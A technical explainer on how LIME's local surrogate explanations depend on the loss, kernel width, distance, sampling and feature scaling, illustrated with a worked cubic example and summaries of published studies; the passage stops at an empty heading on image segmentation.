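# How local explanations of a model depend on the choice of loss, proximity kernel and complexity measure, and why mathematics alone cannot settle these choices

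## What is a local surrogate explanation, and what must be chosen to produce one?

A local surrogate explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. To produce one, an analyst takes a model too complicated to read, fits a much simpler model to its outputs for inputs near that one, and offers the simpler model as the reason for the prediction. The complicated model, written f, is called the black-box model because the analyst uses only its inputs and outputs. The simple model, written g, is called the surrogate. Most surrogates are linear, so the explanation is a short list of coefficients, one for each feature of the input, such as a patient's age.

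Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made this scheme standard with a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any f that can be queried. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor compares the list with what doctors know about flu. The scheme is still in use. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) starts from the same formula and lists more than a dozen variants of it.

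### Why fit near one input

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) motivate LIME in *Explaining the Explainer* by noting that no simple model can imitate a complicated f everywhere. A reasonable fallback is to imitate f in one small region. A smooth curve looks nearly straight under enough magnification, so a linear surrogate has a fair chance there. Local explanations can also better match what the user wants to know. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal to a model overall and hardly at all to one prediction, or the reverse, so a patient asking about one diagnosis has little use for a ranking of features by overall importance.

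They accept that the fallback can fail. If f bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. "Close" also has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure distance and the scale on which a distance counts as small.

### The objective

LIME turns the idea into an optimisation problem. The explanation of f at the input x is

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

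The model f takes an input with d features and returns one number. For a classifier, that number is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. G is the set of candidate surrogates g, such as all linear models. The proximity kernel π_x gives every other point z a weight, which is large if z is near x and small if z is far away. The loss L adds up the differences between g's outputs and f's, weighted by π_x. The complexity measure Ω is larger when g is harder to read. It might be the number of non-zero coefficients for a linear model, or the depth for a decision tree.

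The formula is a template, which Ribeiro and colleagues fill in by choosing a loss, a kernel and a complexity measure. Their loss is the weighted sum of squared differences, Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is a simplified version of z that a person can read, such as a list of which words a text contains. Their kernel is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Their complexity measure, Ω, imposes a hard cap of K features by being zero if g uses at most K and infinite if it uses more. Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so they approximate it by first picking K features with the Lasso (a regression method that drives some coefficients to exactly zero) and then fitting the coefficients of those K by least squares.

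With a hard cap, the plus sign in the objective is a little misleading, because the algorithm never trades some accuracy for more simplicity. As Christoph Molnar notes in the *LIME* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, LIME in practice optimises only the loss, and the user decides the complexity beforehand.

Each choice of loss, kernel and complexity measure turns the template into a different minimisation problem with its own correct answer. A surrogate can therefore be best only for a given choice of all three. The settings are these three choices, together with the sampling and feature representation they rely on.

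### How LIME handles a table of data

The 2016 paper treats text and images. Most of the later analysis concerns tabular data, with one row per case and one column per feature, for which the LIME software has its own procedure. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, reconstruct it from the code. For numerical features, with the standard options, it runs like this:

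1. LIME cuts the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the data. The input x falls into one bin per feature.
2. It generates new points. For each feature of each point it picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, using the mean and spread of the training data there. It draws every feature separately, so correlations in the training data leave no trace in the sample.
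3. It queries f at every new point and records the outputs.
4. It recodes each point as a row of zeros and ones, with a one wherever the point shares x's bin. The input x itself becomes a row of ones.
5. It measures the distance from each row to the row of ones and converts the distance into a weight with the kernel.
6. It runs a weighted linear regression of f's outputs on the zeros and ones.
7. It shows the user the largest coefficients, each with a range of values attached.

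Garreau and von Luxburg ran the procedure on a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston. According to one line of the output, a low share of what the dataset calls "lower status" population had raised the predicted price.

Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for large samples that gives the exact meaning of such a coefficient. Without the penalty and the cap on features, the coefficient of feature j equals the weighted average of f over points whose j-th value shares x's bin, minus the weighted average of f over points whose j-th value lies in any other bin. Together, the two averages cover all the sampled points, including those far from x in every other feature, and the kernel sets each point's weight.

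### The usual defaults and the reasons for them

Few users set all of this by hand. The documentation for the Python LIME package lists a default for every option, without justification. The table shows these defaults alongside any reasons found in the 2016 paper.

| Setting | Default for tabular data | Reason from LIME's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate family | Linear models | They worked well for several models in the authors' experiments |
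| Loss | Squared difference | None |
| Kernel | Exponential | None for this shape |
| Distance | Euclidean, on the zeros and ones | None |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √d | None |
| Sampled points | 5,000 | None, though the paper reports that this many takes under three seconds for a random forest |
| Penalty | Ridge | None |
| Cap on features | 10 | Readability: the cap can be as large as the user can handle |

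The cap K has the best justification, but that justification only supports having some cap, not a particular value. Ribeiro and colleagues held K constant and left other values to future work.

The ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. LIME uses λ = 1, the default in scikit-learn, the general-purpose library it runs on. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 5,000 points this makes no visible difference from ordinary least squares. In their experiment, the coefficients began to shrink only when λ reached 1,000. The penalty has more effect when the kernel width is very small, because the sum of the weights is then small relative to the penalty.

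The kernel width is the default that has drawn the most comment. It is set to 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. The source code, of which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* is a copy, sets it in one line and doesn't explain the 0.75. Molnar asks where the number comes from and knows no good way to find the best width. Seven years after LIME was published, Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, interpreted the default as 75% of the largest possible distance, since two rows of d zeros and ones can be at most √d apart. This interpretation explains the square root, which keeps the width in proportion to that distance as the number of features grows, but not why the proportion should be 75%.

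The code computes a sampled point's weight as √exp(−D²/width²), where D² is the number of features in which the point misses x's bin. A point that shares all of x's bins gets a weight of 1. With the default width, a point that misses in every feature gets exp(−1/1.125), about 0.41, whatever the value of d, so even the most distant points count for at least two fifths as much as the nearest ones. With four equally likely bins per feature, a typical point misses in three quarters of the features and gets a weight of about 0.51.

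Because of the square root in the code, "width" there and σ in the paper are also different quantities, and entering the same number for both gives a neighbourhood √2 times wider in the code. Specialists have made mistakes with such details. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as 0.75d in *Explaining the Explainer* and as √(0.75d) in the later paper, whereas the code uses 0.75√d. With sixteen features, these formulas give 12, about 3.5 and 3, respectively.

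The defaults also vary by data type and tool. For images, the Python package uses a width of 0.25 and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two rows. According to *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, the R version keeps the four bins and the 5,000 points but measures tabular data with Gower distance, which suits mixed numerical and categorical features. It applies a kernel width only if the user selects another distance. Two analysts who keep every default, one in Python and one in R, are therefore solving different problems. Kopper observes in *LIME and Neighborhood* that a local model need not come from weighting a broad sample; one could instead sample more densely near x.

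### Sampling noise and dependence on settings

LIME's explanations can vary for two unrelated reasons, and discussions of its "instability" often run them together.

One is sampling noise. The new points are random, so a second run with identical settings produces a different sample and somewhat different coefficients. LIME is not always robust to this, although Ribeiro and colleagues described it as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel gives distant points less weight. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber ran LIME twice on a model shaped like a sine wave, changing only the seed of the random number generator, and got two completely different explanations. Gruber chose this artificial example to show the problem, and the disagreement almost disappeared with a larger sample. Gruber then explained ten cases ten times each on two real datasets, Boston house prices and bicycle rentals,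 and found that the spread of the coefficients fell steadily as the number of sampled points increased.

For a linear f, Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that the gap between the computed coefficients and a fixed limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of points, so quadrupling the points halves the gap. Their later paper proves convergence to a fixed limit for any f with bounded outputs, under the default procedure without the ridge penalty. The guarantee is weak for narrow kernels because, with a width below 1 and more than about ten features, it soon requires an impractical number of points.

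The other kind of variation is in the limit itself. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, the limit depends on f and x's bins, and also on the kernel width, the number of bins, their boundaries, and the means and spreads used for sampling. Changing the width changes the limit and in some cases reverses its sign. Increasing n brings the coefficients closer to the limit for the chosen settings.

An analyst who runs LIME a hundred times and sees the same coefficients every time has good evidence that sampling noise is low, but hasn't learned what another kernel width would have given. The usual stability scores have the same limitation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos rightly list instability and the difficulty of tuning as separate problems, and they score stability by the average similarity between explanations from repeated random samples. Two widths that yield contradictory explanations could therefore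 both score close to the maximum of 1.

### An example with nothing hidden

To study dependence on settings alone, it helps to have a model that anyone can inspect and a neighbourhood that needs no random sampling. The example used from here on is

f(x1, x2) = x1³ − 3x1 + x2,

with the prediction to be explained at the origin, where x1 = x2 = 0 and f = 0. The surrogate is linear in the features themselves, without bins: g(x1, x2) = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2. The neighbourhood is a Gaussian centred on the origin with standard deviation s in each direction, so that roughly two thirds of the weight along each axis lies within a distance s of zero. The single number s covers both sampling and weighting. If an analyst draws points from a Gaussian of standard deviation τ around the origin and weights them with a kernel exp(−D²/2ν²), the weighted set is again Gaussian, with s² = τ²ν²/(τ² + ν²). Unless a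 later section changes them, the loss is the squared difference and there is no complexity penalty. Because f is a polynomial, exact integrals can replace averages over sampled points, which removes sampling noise entirely.

The feature x2 is the easy part. It adds its own value to the output everywhere, with slope 1. The feature x1 behaves differently at different distances, as a few values along the line x2 = 0 make plain:

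| x1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x1, 0) | −18 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 18 |

The graph's slope at the origin, from the derivative 3x1² − 3, is −3. The graph levels out at x1 = −1 and x1 = 1, and beyond those points it rises ever more steeply. The straight line through the points at x1 = −1 and x1 = 1 has slope −2, and the line through the points at x1 = −2 and x1 = 2 has slope 1. Both lines pass through the origin and summarise the same known function around the same input, but they give opposite directions for the effect of x1 on the output. A line fitted over the whole neighbourhood has to balance the falling middle against the rising sides, and the formula for f does not fix how far the neighbourhood should extend into those sides.

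## How does the explanation change with the width of the neighbourhood?

For the running example, a few lines of algebra give the coefficient of x1 at every width. Write E[·] for the average over the Gaussian neighbourhood with standard deviation s. The surrogate minimises E[(f − a − b1·x1 − b2·x2)²]. Because x1 and x2 are independent and average zero, the best b1 doesn't depend on a or b2:

b1 = E[x1·f] / E[x1²] = (E[x1⁴] − 3E[x1²]) / E[x1²] = (3s⁴ − 3s²) / s² = 3s² − 3.

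The third step uses the standard result that the fourth power of a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance s² averages 3s⁴. The same calculation gives b2 = 1 and a = 0 at every width.

| Width s | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Share of the weight where f falls as x1 rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 68% |
| 1.2 | +1.32 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | +9 | 1 | 38% |

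An analyst who picks s = 0.5 reports that x1 lowers the output, while one who picks s = 2 reports that x1 raises it, and by nine times as much as x2 does. Neither has made a mistake, because each coefficient is the only one that minimises the squared error at its width, and there is no sampling noise.

By Stein's lemma, the least-squares coefficient of a feature in a Gaussian neighbourhood equals the average slope of f in that feature. The slope in x1 is 3x1² − 3, which is negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside. At s = 0.5 nearly all the weight lies between −1 and 1, so the average is close to the slope of −3 at the origin. At s = 1.2 most of the weight still lies in that interval, but the coefficient is positive because the steep positive slopes farther out outweigh the negative ones in the average. The slope never drops below −3 but reaches +24 at x1 = 3.

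At s = 1, f has a variance of 7 in the neighbourhood, of which x1 contributes 6 and x2 contributes 1, yet the coefficient of x1 is zero. This is because f both falls and rises as x1 increases, and these changes cancel in a straight-line summary. This zero is the value most likely to mislead, since a reader would take it to mean that x1 has no influence. x2 has the larger coefficient in absolute value for widths between about 0.82 and 1.15, and x1 has the larger one at all other widths.

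*BayLIME* (2020), which describes a Bayesian variant of LIME, proposes measuring this kind of dependence by the largest change in the list of coefficients per unit change in kernel width. For the running example, with s from 0.5 to 2, the result is 12. This value depends on the range of widths, which the analyst has to supply.

### A linear model seen through bins

When f is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the width doesn't affect the explanation from a surrogate that uses the raw features. But tabular LIME fits its surrogate to zeros and ones that record whether a sampled point shares the input's bin, and the width can change that explanation even when f is linear.

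Garreau and von Luxburg proved this in *Explaining the Explainer* with an exact formula for the linear model f(z) = a1·z1 + … + ad·zd + b. They assume that LIME draws each feature independently from a Gaussian with mean μj and a common standard deviation σ, and that the bins are the exact quartiles of that Gaussian. They also assume no penalty, and replace the default weights, which count mismatched bins, with exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the ordinary distance between the sampled point and the input x.

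Along feature j, sampling and weighting then combine into a single Gaussian, as they do in the running example. Its variance is s² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²), and its mean is

mj = (ν²μj + σ²xj) / (ν² + σ²).

A narrow kernel puts this mean close to the input's own value xj, and a wide one moves it towards the training mean μj. Let q− and q+ be the edges of the input's bin, and let αj be the share of the combined Gaussian that lies between them. The coefficient that LIME approaches with many samples is

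βj = −aj·θj / (αj(1 − αj)), with θj = (s/√(2π)) · [exp(−(q+ − mj)²/2s²) − exp(−(q− − mj)²/2s²)].

The expression simplifies to aj times the difference between the weighted mean of feature j inside the input's bin and its weighted mean outside. The coefficient is therefore proportional to aj, the partial derivative of f, and a feature that doesn't affect f gets a coefficient of zero. But the factor multiplying aj depends on the width, because changing the width shifts weight among the points outside the bin.

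Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula by running LIME 20 times, with 10,000 points each time, on f = 10x1 − 10x2 with eight further features that f ignores. At a width of 1, the theoretical coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, and the runs clustered around these values. The eight unused features had coefficients of zero, apart from noise. LIME therefore identified the right two features, but made one look almost three times as important as the other, even though their slopes in f are equal and opposite. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users shouldn't rely much on the size of a coefficient. They also report that in the same experiment at a width of 0.53, the second feature disappears from the explanation while the first keeps a non-zero coefficient.

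The factor is zero when θj is zero, which happens when the mean mj sits exactly halfway between the bin's edges. Solving for the width gives

ν² = σ²(2xj − q− − q+) / (q− + q+ − 2μj),

and a feature can vanish only if the right-hand side is positive. In words, the middle of the bin must lie between the training mean and the input's value, so that some width places mj on it. With four bins, only the two inner ones have a middle, since the outer two extend to infinity. The inputs at risk are those in the outer half of an inner bin, between about 0.34 and 0.67 standard deviations from the mean. If the data are normally distributed, just under a quarter of inputs fall there on any given feature, and the width that removes the feature is always less than one standard deviation.

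For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an input value of 0.5, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.43·aj with a very wide kernel, 0.13·aj at a width of 1, zero at about 0.69, and −0.19·aj at 0.4. Below the critical width, the coefficient has the wrong sign, so a feature that raises the output everywhere appears to lower it.

### The default weights behave differently

Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, keeps the weights that the software uses by default and allows any bins, means and spreads. For a linear f, Garreau and von Luxburg find that the coefficient becomes

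βj = aj × (mean of feature j in the input's bin − average of its means in the other bins).

The coefficient no longer depends on the width, although changing the number of bins can still change its size or cancel it.

They suggest that the two papers disagree mainly because the earlier one used the same mean and spread for every bin, but the weights explain the disagreement better, because the new formula also holds when the means and spreads are identical. Under the default weights, a sampled value in the next bin counts the same as one at the far end of the range, so changing the kernel width changes the weight of all the outside bins equally and doesn't change their average. With true distances, a narrower kernel discounts the far bins more than the near ones, which changes the average outside the bin.

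Working through their formula for additive models, which are sums of functions of single features, shows that the width cancels there too. The running example is additive, so default tabular LIME, which bins the features, would give x1 the same coefficient at every kernel width, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the small ridge penalty. The coefficient would still depend on the bin edges.

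Width matters when features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The proximity kernel then sets how much weight goes to points where the other features differ from the input. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth model with interactions, on a dataset of wines and ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths. The coefficients of the first four features varied with the width, and the third changed sign. They call this worrying, since a user who trusts the output would think the feature had a positive influence at one width and a negative influence at another.

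### Very small widths

When a wide neighbourhood blurs the explanation, shrinking it can help. In the running example, the coefficient of x1 approaches −3, the slope at the origin, as s approaches zero, but in LIME itself shrinking the neighbourhood can fail completely.

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data, with feature binning turned off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, so the surrogate predicted the same output everywhere and did not explain the forest's predictions. At 0.75 they got a proper explanation, and at 100 they got another with the features in a different order.

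They traced the empty explanation to LIME's broad sampling, which does not depend on the kernel width. With a narrow kernel, almost all the weight therefore falls on the input itself, and a constant fits that single point perfectly. The wine data have 13 features, so on a standardised scale a typical sampled point lies at a squared distance of 13 or more from the input. At a width of 0.1, the Python package's formula gives such a point a weight below e⁻⁶⁰⁰.

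At very small widths, the ridge penalty outweighs the tiny weighted errors and pushes every coefficient to zero. This also explains why *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states that coefficients tend to zero as the width approaches zero, since its experiments all used LIME's default penalty. Without a penalty, the claim is not true in general, because the paper's own formula gives a linear model the same coefficient at every width.

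Gaudel and colleagues remedy this by drawing the points near the input, from a distribution whose spread is the chosen width, and weighting them equally. As the width shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients then approach the gradient of f at the input. Gaudel and colleagues argue that the gradient is a desirable target because it has a definite meaning, namely the rate at which the output changes with each feature at that point.

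That argument for treating the limit at zero as the right width is weak for many of the models people want to explain. A decision tree or random forest is constant except for jumps at its thresholds, so its gradient is zero at nearly every input. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that for such models their method also returns zeros at small widths, and that these zeros are mathematically correct but useless. To a user, they look identical to the empty explanation that results from a lack of nearby samples, although they come from the shape of the model. Gaudel and colleagues advise choosing a larger width, but this leaves open how large it should be.

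### Evidence from trained models

Algebra shows that a coefficient's sign can change with the width, but not how often this happens in practice. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give one of the few direct counts. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. For the remaining applicants, they computed LIME coefficients at two widths, the median distance between pairs of data points (a common rule of thumb) and half that distance. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

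Amoukou and Brunel present this as the result of "slightly modifying the bandwidth", but halving it is more than a slight change. With a Gaussian kernel, it reduces the weight of a point at the median distance from 0.61 to 0.14. Still, a careful analyst might defend either width, and nothing in the data shows that either is wrong.

A more serious limitation is that they report no repeated runs at a fixed width, so the 20% mixes the effect of width with sampling noise. A coefficient whose true value is zero has an even chance of changing sign between any two runs, whatever the widths. If two fifths of the coefficients were truly zero, noise alone would produce the whole 20%. That is plausible with 20 features, several of them probably minor. They also don't say whether the coefficients that changed sign were large enough for a user to see. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations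 of real models vary with the settings and the seed together, but it doesn't measure how much of the variation is due to width.

The missing control, which takes little compute, is to run LIME twice at the same width with different seeds, count the sign changes, and compare that count with the one between widths. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures such a "seed-noise floor" for LIME, but in a different setting, where what varies is how a feature is divided into bins.

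A simulation with a known answer avoids part of the problem. In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) simulated data that follow an AND gate: the outcome is 1 if v1 and v2 both exceed −1/3, and 0 otherwise. A third feature has no effect. Where v2 is below −1/3, v1 has no effect on the outcome either, so a local explanation there should give v1 a coefficient near zero. They trained a random forest on 400 such cases and ran LIME with neighbourhood widths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 times the median distance between points.

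The smaller widths recovered the pattern more clearly. With LIME's default settings, the importance of v1 did not differ discernibly between the region where v1 matters and the region where it doesn't. A wide kernel includes many points with v2 above −1/3, and the surrogate averages the effect of v1 over all of them. Bladen and colleagues could tell which widths were better only because they had designed the data.

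Narrowing the kernel may not make an explanation local enough, even when the analyst knows what to look for. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tests LIME on two interleaved crescents of points, a standard toy problem with two features. Reducing the width from the default of about 1.06 to 0.5 brought LIME's line closer to the nearby border between the classes, but not close enough to approximate it well. The paper attributes this to LIME's sampling from the whole dataset, which pulls the fit towards global effects even though distant points get less weight.

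Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) ran the broadest sweep of widths in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, testing six widths on five datasets with three types of model. They measured how far the surrogate's outputs were from the model's, but not how the coefficients changed. For a neural network on wine data, the root mean squared error between LIME's outputs and the network's probabilities rose from 0.064 at a width of 0.1 to 0.811 at a width of 4.

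An error of 0.811 is suspiciously large, because a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5, and a least-squares fit cannot do worse than the best constant on the points it was fitted to. The surrogate must therefore have been fitted to one neighbourhood and tested on another. Shrestha and colleagues drew their test points directly around the input, whereas LIME draws its points across the whole dataset and reweights them.

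Their results for LEMON, another method with a linear surrogate, are a fairer guide because LEMON samples from the same kind of neighbourhood as the test. Its error on the same task rose from 0.007 to 0.339 as the neighbourhood widened. The network is therefore close to linear within a small region around a typical wine but far from linear across a large one, so the surrogate's coefficients can change with the width.

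The error doesn't always grow as the neighbourhood widens. For a naive Bayes classifier on data about liver patients, LIME's error peaked at 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and fell to 0.023 at a width of 4. This is probably because the classifier's output changes sharply near the typical input but is almost constant over most of a wide region, where a flat surrogate fits well. An explanation can therefore match the model well at a large width and still miss a sharp change close to the input.

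### When the width hardly matters

By Stein's lemma, the width affects the coefficients of the running example's kind of surrogate only if the average slope changes as the neighbourhood grows. The slope in x2 is 1 everywhere, so its coefficient never changes. If f is quadratic, the coefficients also stay the same in a neighbourhood centred on the input, because the slope rises on one side of the input by as much as it falls on the other. The cubic term in x1 makes the slope rise on both sides, so the x1 coefficient changes with the width. LIME's own sampling is centred on the training data and not on the input, so the rises and falls in slope need not cancel, and even a quadratic model can give coefficients that change with the width.

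Widening the kernel also has little further effect once it is much wider than the spread of the sampled points. Suppose the points in the running example come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 2. A kernel of width ν then gives s² = 4ν²/(4 + ν²). The coefficient of x1 is zero at a kernel width of about 1.15, 3 at a width of 2, and 8.5 at a width of 10, and it stays below 9 however wide the kernel is. If the points had a standard deviation of 1 instead, the coefficient would be negative at every kernel width, because s would always be less than 1.

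Default tabular LIME is often close to this plateau. With 13 features and four bins each, 25% of the sampled points fall in the input's own bin on any one feature, and the default kernel raises their weighted share to only 26%. Doubling the kernel width barely changes this share, while halving it raises the share to 30%.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, and consider the default satisfactory, because large widths keep the user away from the region where coefficients vanish or change sign. But at large widths the kernel does little to make the explanation local. On the AND-gate data, LIME then gives v1 a substantial coefficient for inputs where changing v1 would not change the outcome. This coefficient is stable, but it describes the effect of v1 averaged over the sampled data. A narrower kernel may be better for a user who wants to know about one case, even though its coefficients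 depend more on the exact width.

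## Does it matter how distance, features and samples are defined?

A kernel width has no meaning until the analyst also fixes how to sample points and how to measure their distance from the input. In the running example, the coefficient of x1 is 3s² − 3, where s² = τ²ν²/(τ² + ν²), τ is the sampling spread and ν is the kernel width. Two analysts who both report a kernel width of 2 can therefore get opposite signs for this coefficient if their sampling spreads differ.

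| Mean of the sampled x1 | Sampling spread τ | Kernel width ν | Combined width s | Coefficient of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 | +1.32 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | +1.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | +1.32 |

Swapping the values of τ and ν changes nothing, because the formula is symmetric in them. In the last row the points scatter around x1 = 1, as they would if the analyst sampled around a training mean of 1. The kernel moves the centre of the neighbourhood back towards the input, but only to 0.8, where the average slope is 3(0.8 + 0.8²) − 3. Moving the sampling centre by one unit changes the coefficient as much as raising the spread from 1 to 1.5.

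Published descriptions of LIME differ on where that centre is. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) puts it at the input, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* puts it at the training mean, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes both versions. With the default bins, neither location is quite right, because LIME picks each bin with equal probability wherever the input lies.

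The kernel and the sampling distribution affect the limiting surrogate only through their product, whether or not they are Gaussian. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proved in *GLIME* that, in the limit of many samples, weighting points from a distribution P with a kernel π gives the same surrogate as drawing equally weighted points from a distribution proportional to π·P. Gaudel and colleagues had proved the same for LIME's rows of zeros and ones. If there is a penalty, the analyst must also divide it by the average weight when using equally weighted points. The two methods need different numbers of samples to approach the same surrogate.

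### The shape of the neighbourhood

Two neighbourhoods with the same centre and standard deviation can give coefficients with opposite signs. For any symmetric neighbourhood in which x1 and x2 are independent, the coefficient of x1 is E[x1⁴]/E[x1²] − 3. A uniform distribution with standard deviation s runs from −√3·s to √3·s, so its coefficient is 1.8s² − 3. At s = 1.2, the Gaussian gives +1.32 and the uniform gives −0.41. They differ because the uniform stops at about ±2.08, while the Gaussian has 8% of its weight beyond those points, where f climbs most steeply.

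*On the overlooked issue* lists Gaussian sampling for LIME and uniform sampling for a related method, GSLS. Kopper doesn't expect the type of kernel to matter as much as its width, and the running example partly supports this, because widening the uniform neighbourhood to s = 1.55 brings its coefficient up to +1.32 as well. But the equivalent width depends on the model, so no general conversion table is possible. To give the same coefficient, a uniform neighbourhood must be 1.29 times as wide as a Gaussian one when the model has a cubic term, and 1.40 times as wide when it has a fifth-power term.

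### Distance

For text, LIME removes words at random and measures the cosine distance from the original. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that a sample's weight therefore depends only on how many words are removed. If k of d words remain, the distance is 1 − √(k/d), so removing "not" gives the same distance as removing "the".

The Python package measures images in the same way, by comparing lists of visible and hidden segments, so hiding a patch of sky counts as much as hiding a face. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) replaces this distance with a measure of how similar two images look to people. LIME's samples are far from the input when distance is measured in pixel values. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Tan and colleagues found a typical distance of about 0.7 times the length of the original image's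 pixel vector.

The same kernel width can give very different weights under different distances. Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's unstable image explanations to tiny sample weights. Using the default width of 0.25, they calculate that a sample with half of its 20 segments hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. That is correct for the Euclidean distance in their formula, but the LIME package pairs 0.25 with cosine distance, and its formula gives the same sample a weight of about 0.50.

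Software can likewise carry a kernel width from one distance scale to another. The text code multiplies cosine distance by 100, so its default width is 25. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, part of a toolkit that wraps the LIME package, has the same default for tabular data, where the distance can't exceed √d for d features. With 13 features, a point that misses the input's bin on every one would still get a weight of 0.99, so the kernel would weight all samples almost equally.

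### Units and mixed data

Suppose x1 in the running example is a length in metres. With τ = 1.5 and ν = 2, the coefficient is +1.32 per metre. If the length is recorded in centimetres instead, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, the coefficient becomes −3.00 per metre. This happens because a difference of one metre is now a distance of 100, so a kernel of width 2 reaches only about two centimetres along that axis. R Documentation's *LocalModel*, the manual page for a LIME-like method in the R package iml, warns that the original scale of the features may influence the results.

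Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, as do LIME's default bins, because the quartiles move with the data. Neither method settles whether a unit of distance in one feature is the same as a unit in another, a question Molnar raises in *LIME*. Standardising assumes that one standard deviation of age equals one standard deviation of income, so the number of years treated as equal to a given difference in income changes with the dataset.

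When data mix numerical and categorical features, the analyst must also decide how much a mismatched category counts relative to a numerical difference. Gower distance divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, counts each mismatched category as 1, and averages the results. If incomes run from 0 to 100,000, a gap of 50,000 counts as 0.5. If the data also include one person who earns a million, the same gap counts as 0.05, while a difference in marital status still counts as 1. Kopper describes an alternative by Huang, which adds the numerical distance to λ times the number of mismatched categories. The analyst chooses λ, and Huang recommends the average standard deviation of the numerical features. Kopper thinks the choice of distance is the least arbitrary part of defining the neighbourhood, which is fair for numerical features on a common scale but harder to accept for mixed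 data, because the model doesn't determine how to weigh categories against numbers.

Gower distance still comes with a setting that controls the size of the neighbourhood, although R Documentation lists the absence of a kernel width as an advantage of using it. In iml, a point's weight is one minus its Gower distance, all raised to a power that the user can change. At a distance of 0.3, raising the power from 1 to 5 cuts the weight from 0.7 to 0.17. The R version of LIME by Hvitfeldt and colleagues has an almost identically named setting, but it applies the power to the distance itself. If the weight is then one minus the result, the same change raises it from 0.7 to 0.998. A user who switched from iml to this package and raised the power to make an explanation more local would therefore make it less local.

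### Points that could not occur

LIME draws each feature separately, so it may generate a sample describing a three-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. It then fits the surrogate to the model's output for that sample.

Suppose that x1 and x2 in the running example are always equal in real data. Then f and a second model, h = f + 5(x1 − x2), give the same output for every real case. With independent sampling at s = 1, however, the coefficients of x1 and x2 are 0 and 1 for f, but 5 and −4 for h. Each pair of coefficients correctly describes its own model over the sampled points, but a user who cares only about real cases gets contradictory explanations of models that behave identically on those cases.

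Sampling only realistic points, along the line x1 = x2, removes the contradiction. But the regression can then determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 1 for both models, and not how that sum is divided between the features.

It is unclear how often this distorts explanations in practice. Gruber points out that a cluster of unrealistic points near the input could make an explanation untrustworthy even when the surrogate fits well. Gruber did not encounter this problem and suggests that most of the models used behave smoothly where data are scarce, but these are informal observations from a small set of experiments.

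Many variants of LIME change the sampling. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists one that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the data and another that samples using a neural network trained to compress and rebuild the data. The iml method uses the real dataset instead of sampling, which preserves the correlations, but the surrogate then has only as many cases near the input as the dataset contains.

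*SurvLIMEpy* (2023), which covers models that predict survival times, notes that the original LIME paper doesn't specify how to generate neighbours. SurvLIMEpy samples around the input and sets the spread using a rule for estimating probability densities, which multiplies each feature's standard deviation by [4/(n(p + 2))]^(1/(p + 4)) for n cases and p features. With ten features, that factor is 0.67 for 100 cases and 0.41 for 100,000, so an analyst who supplies more data gets a narrower neighbourhood even if the model hasn't changed.

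### Cutting up an image

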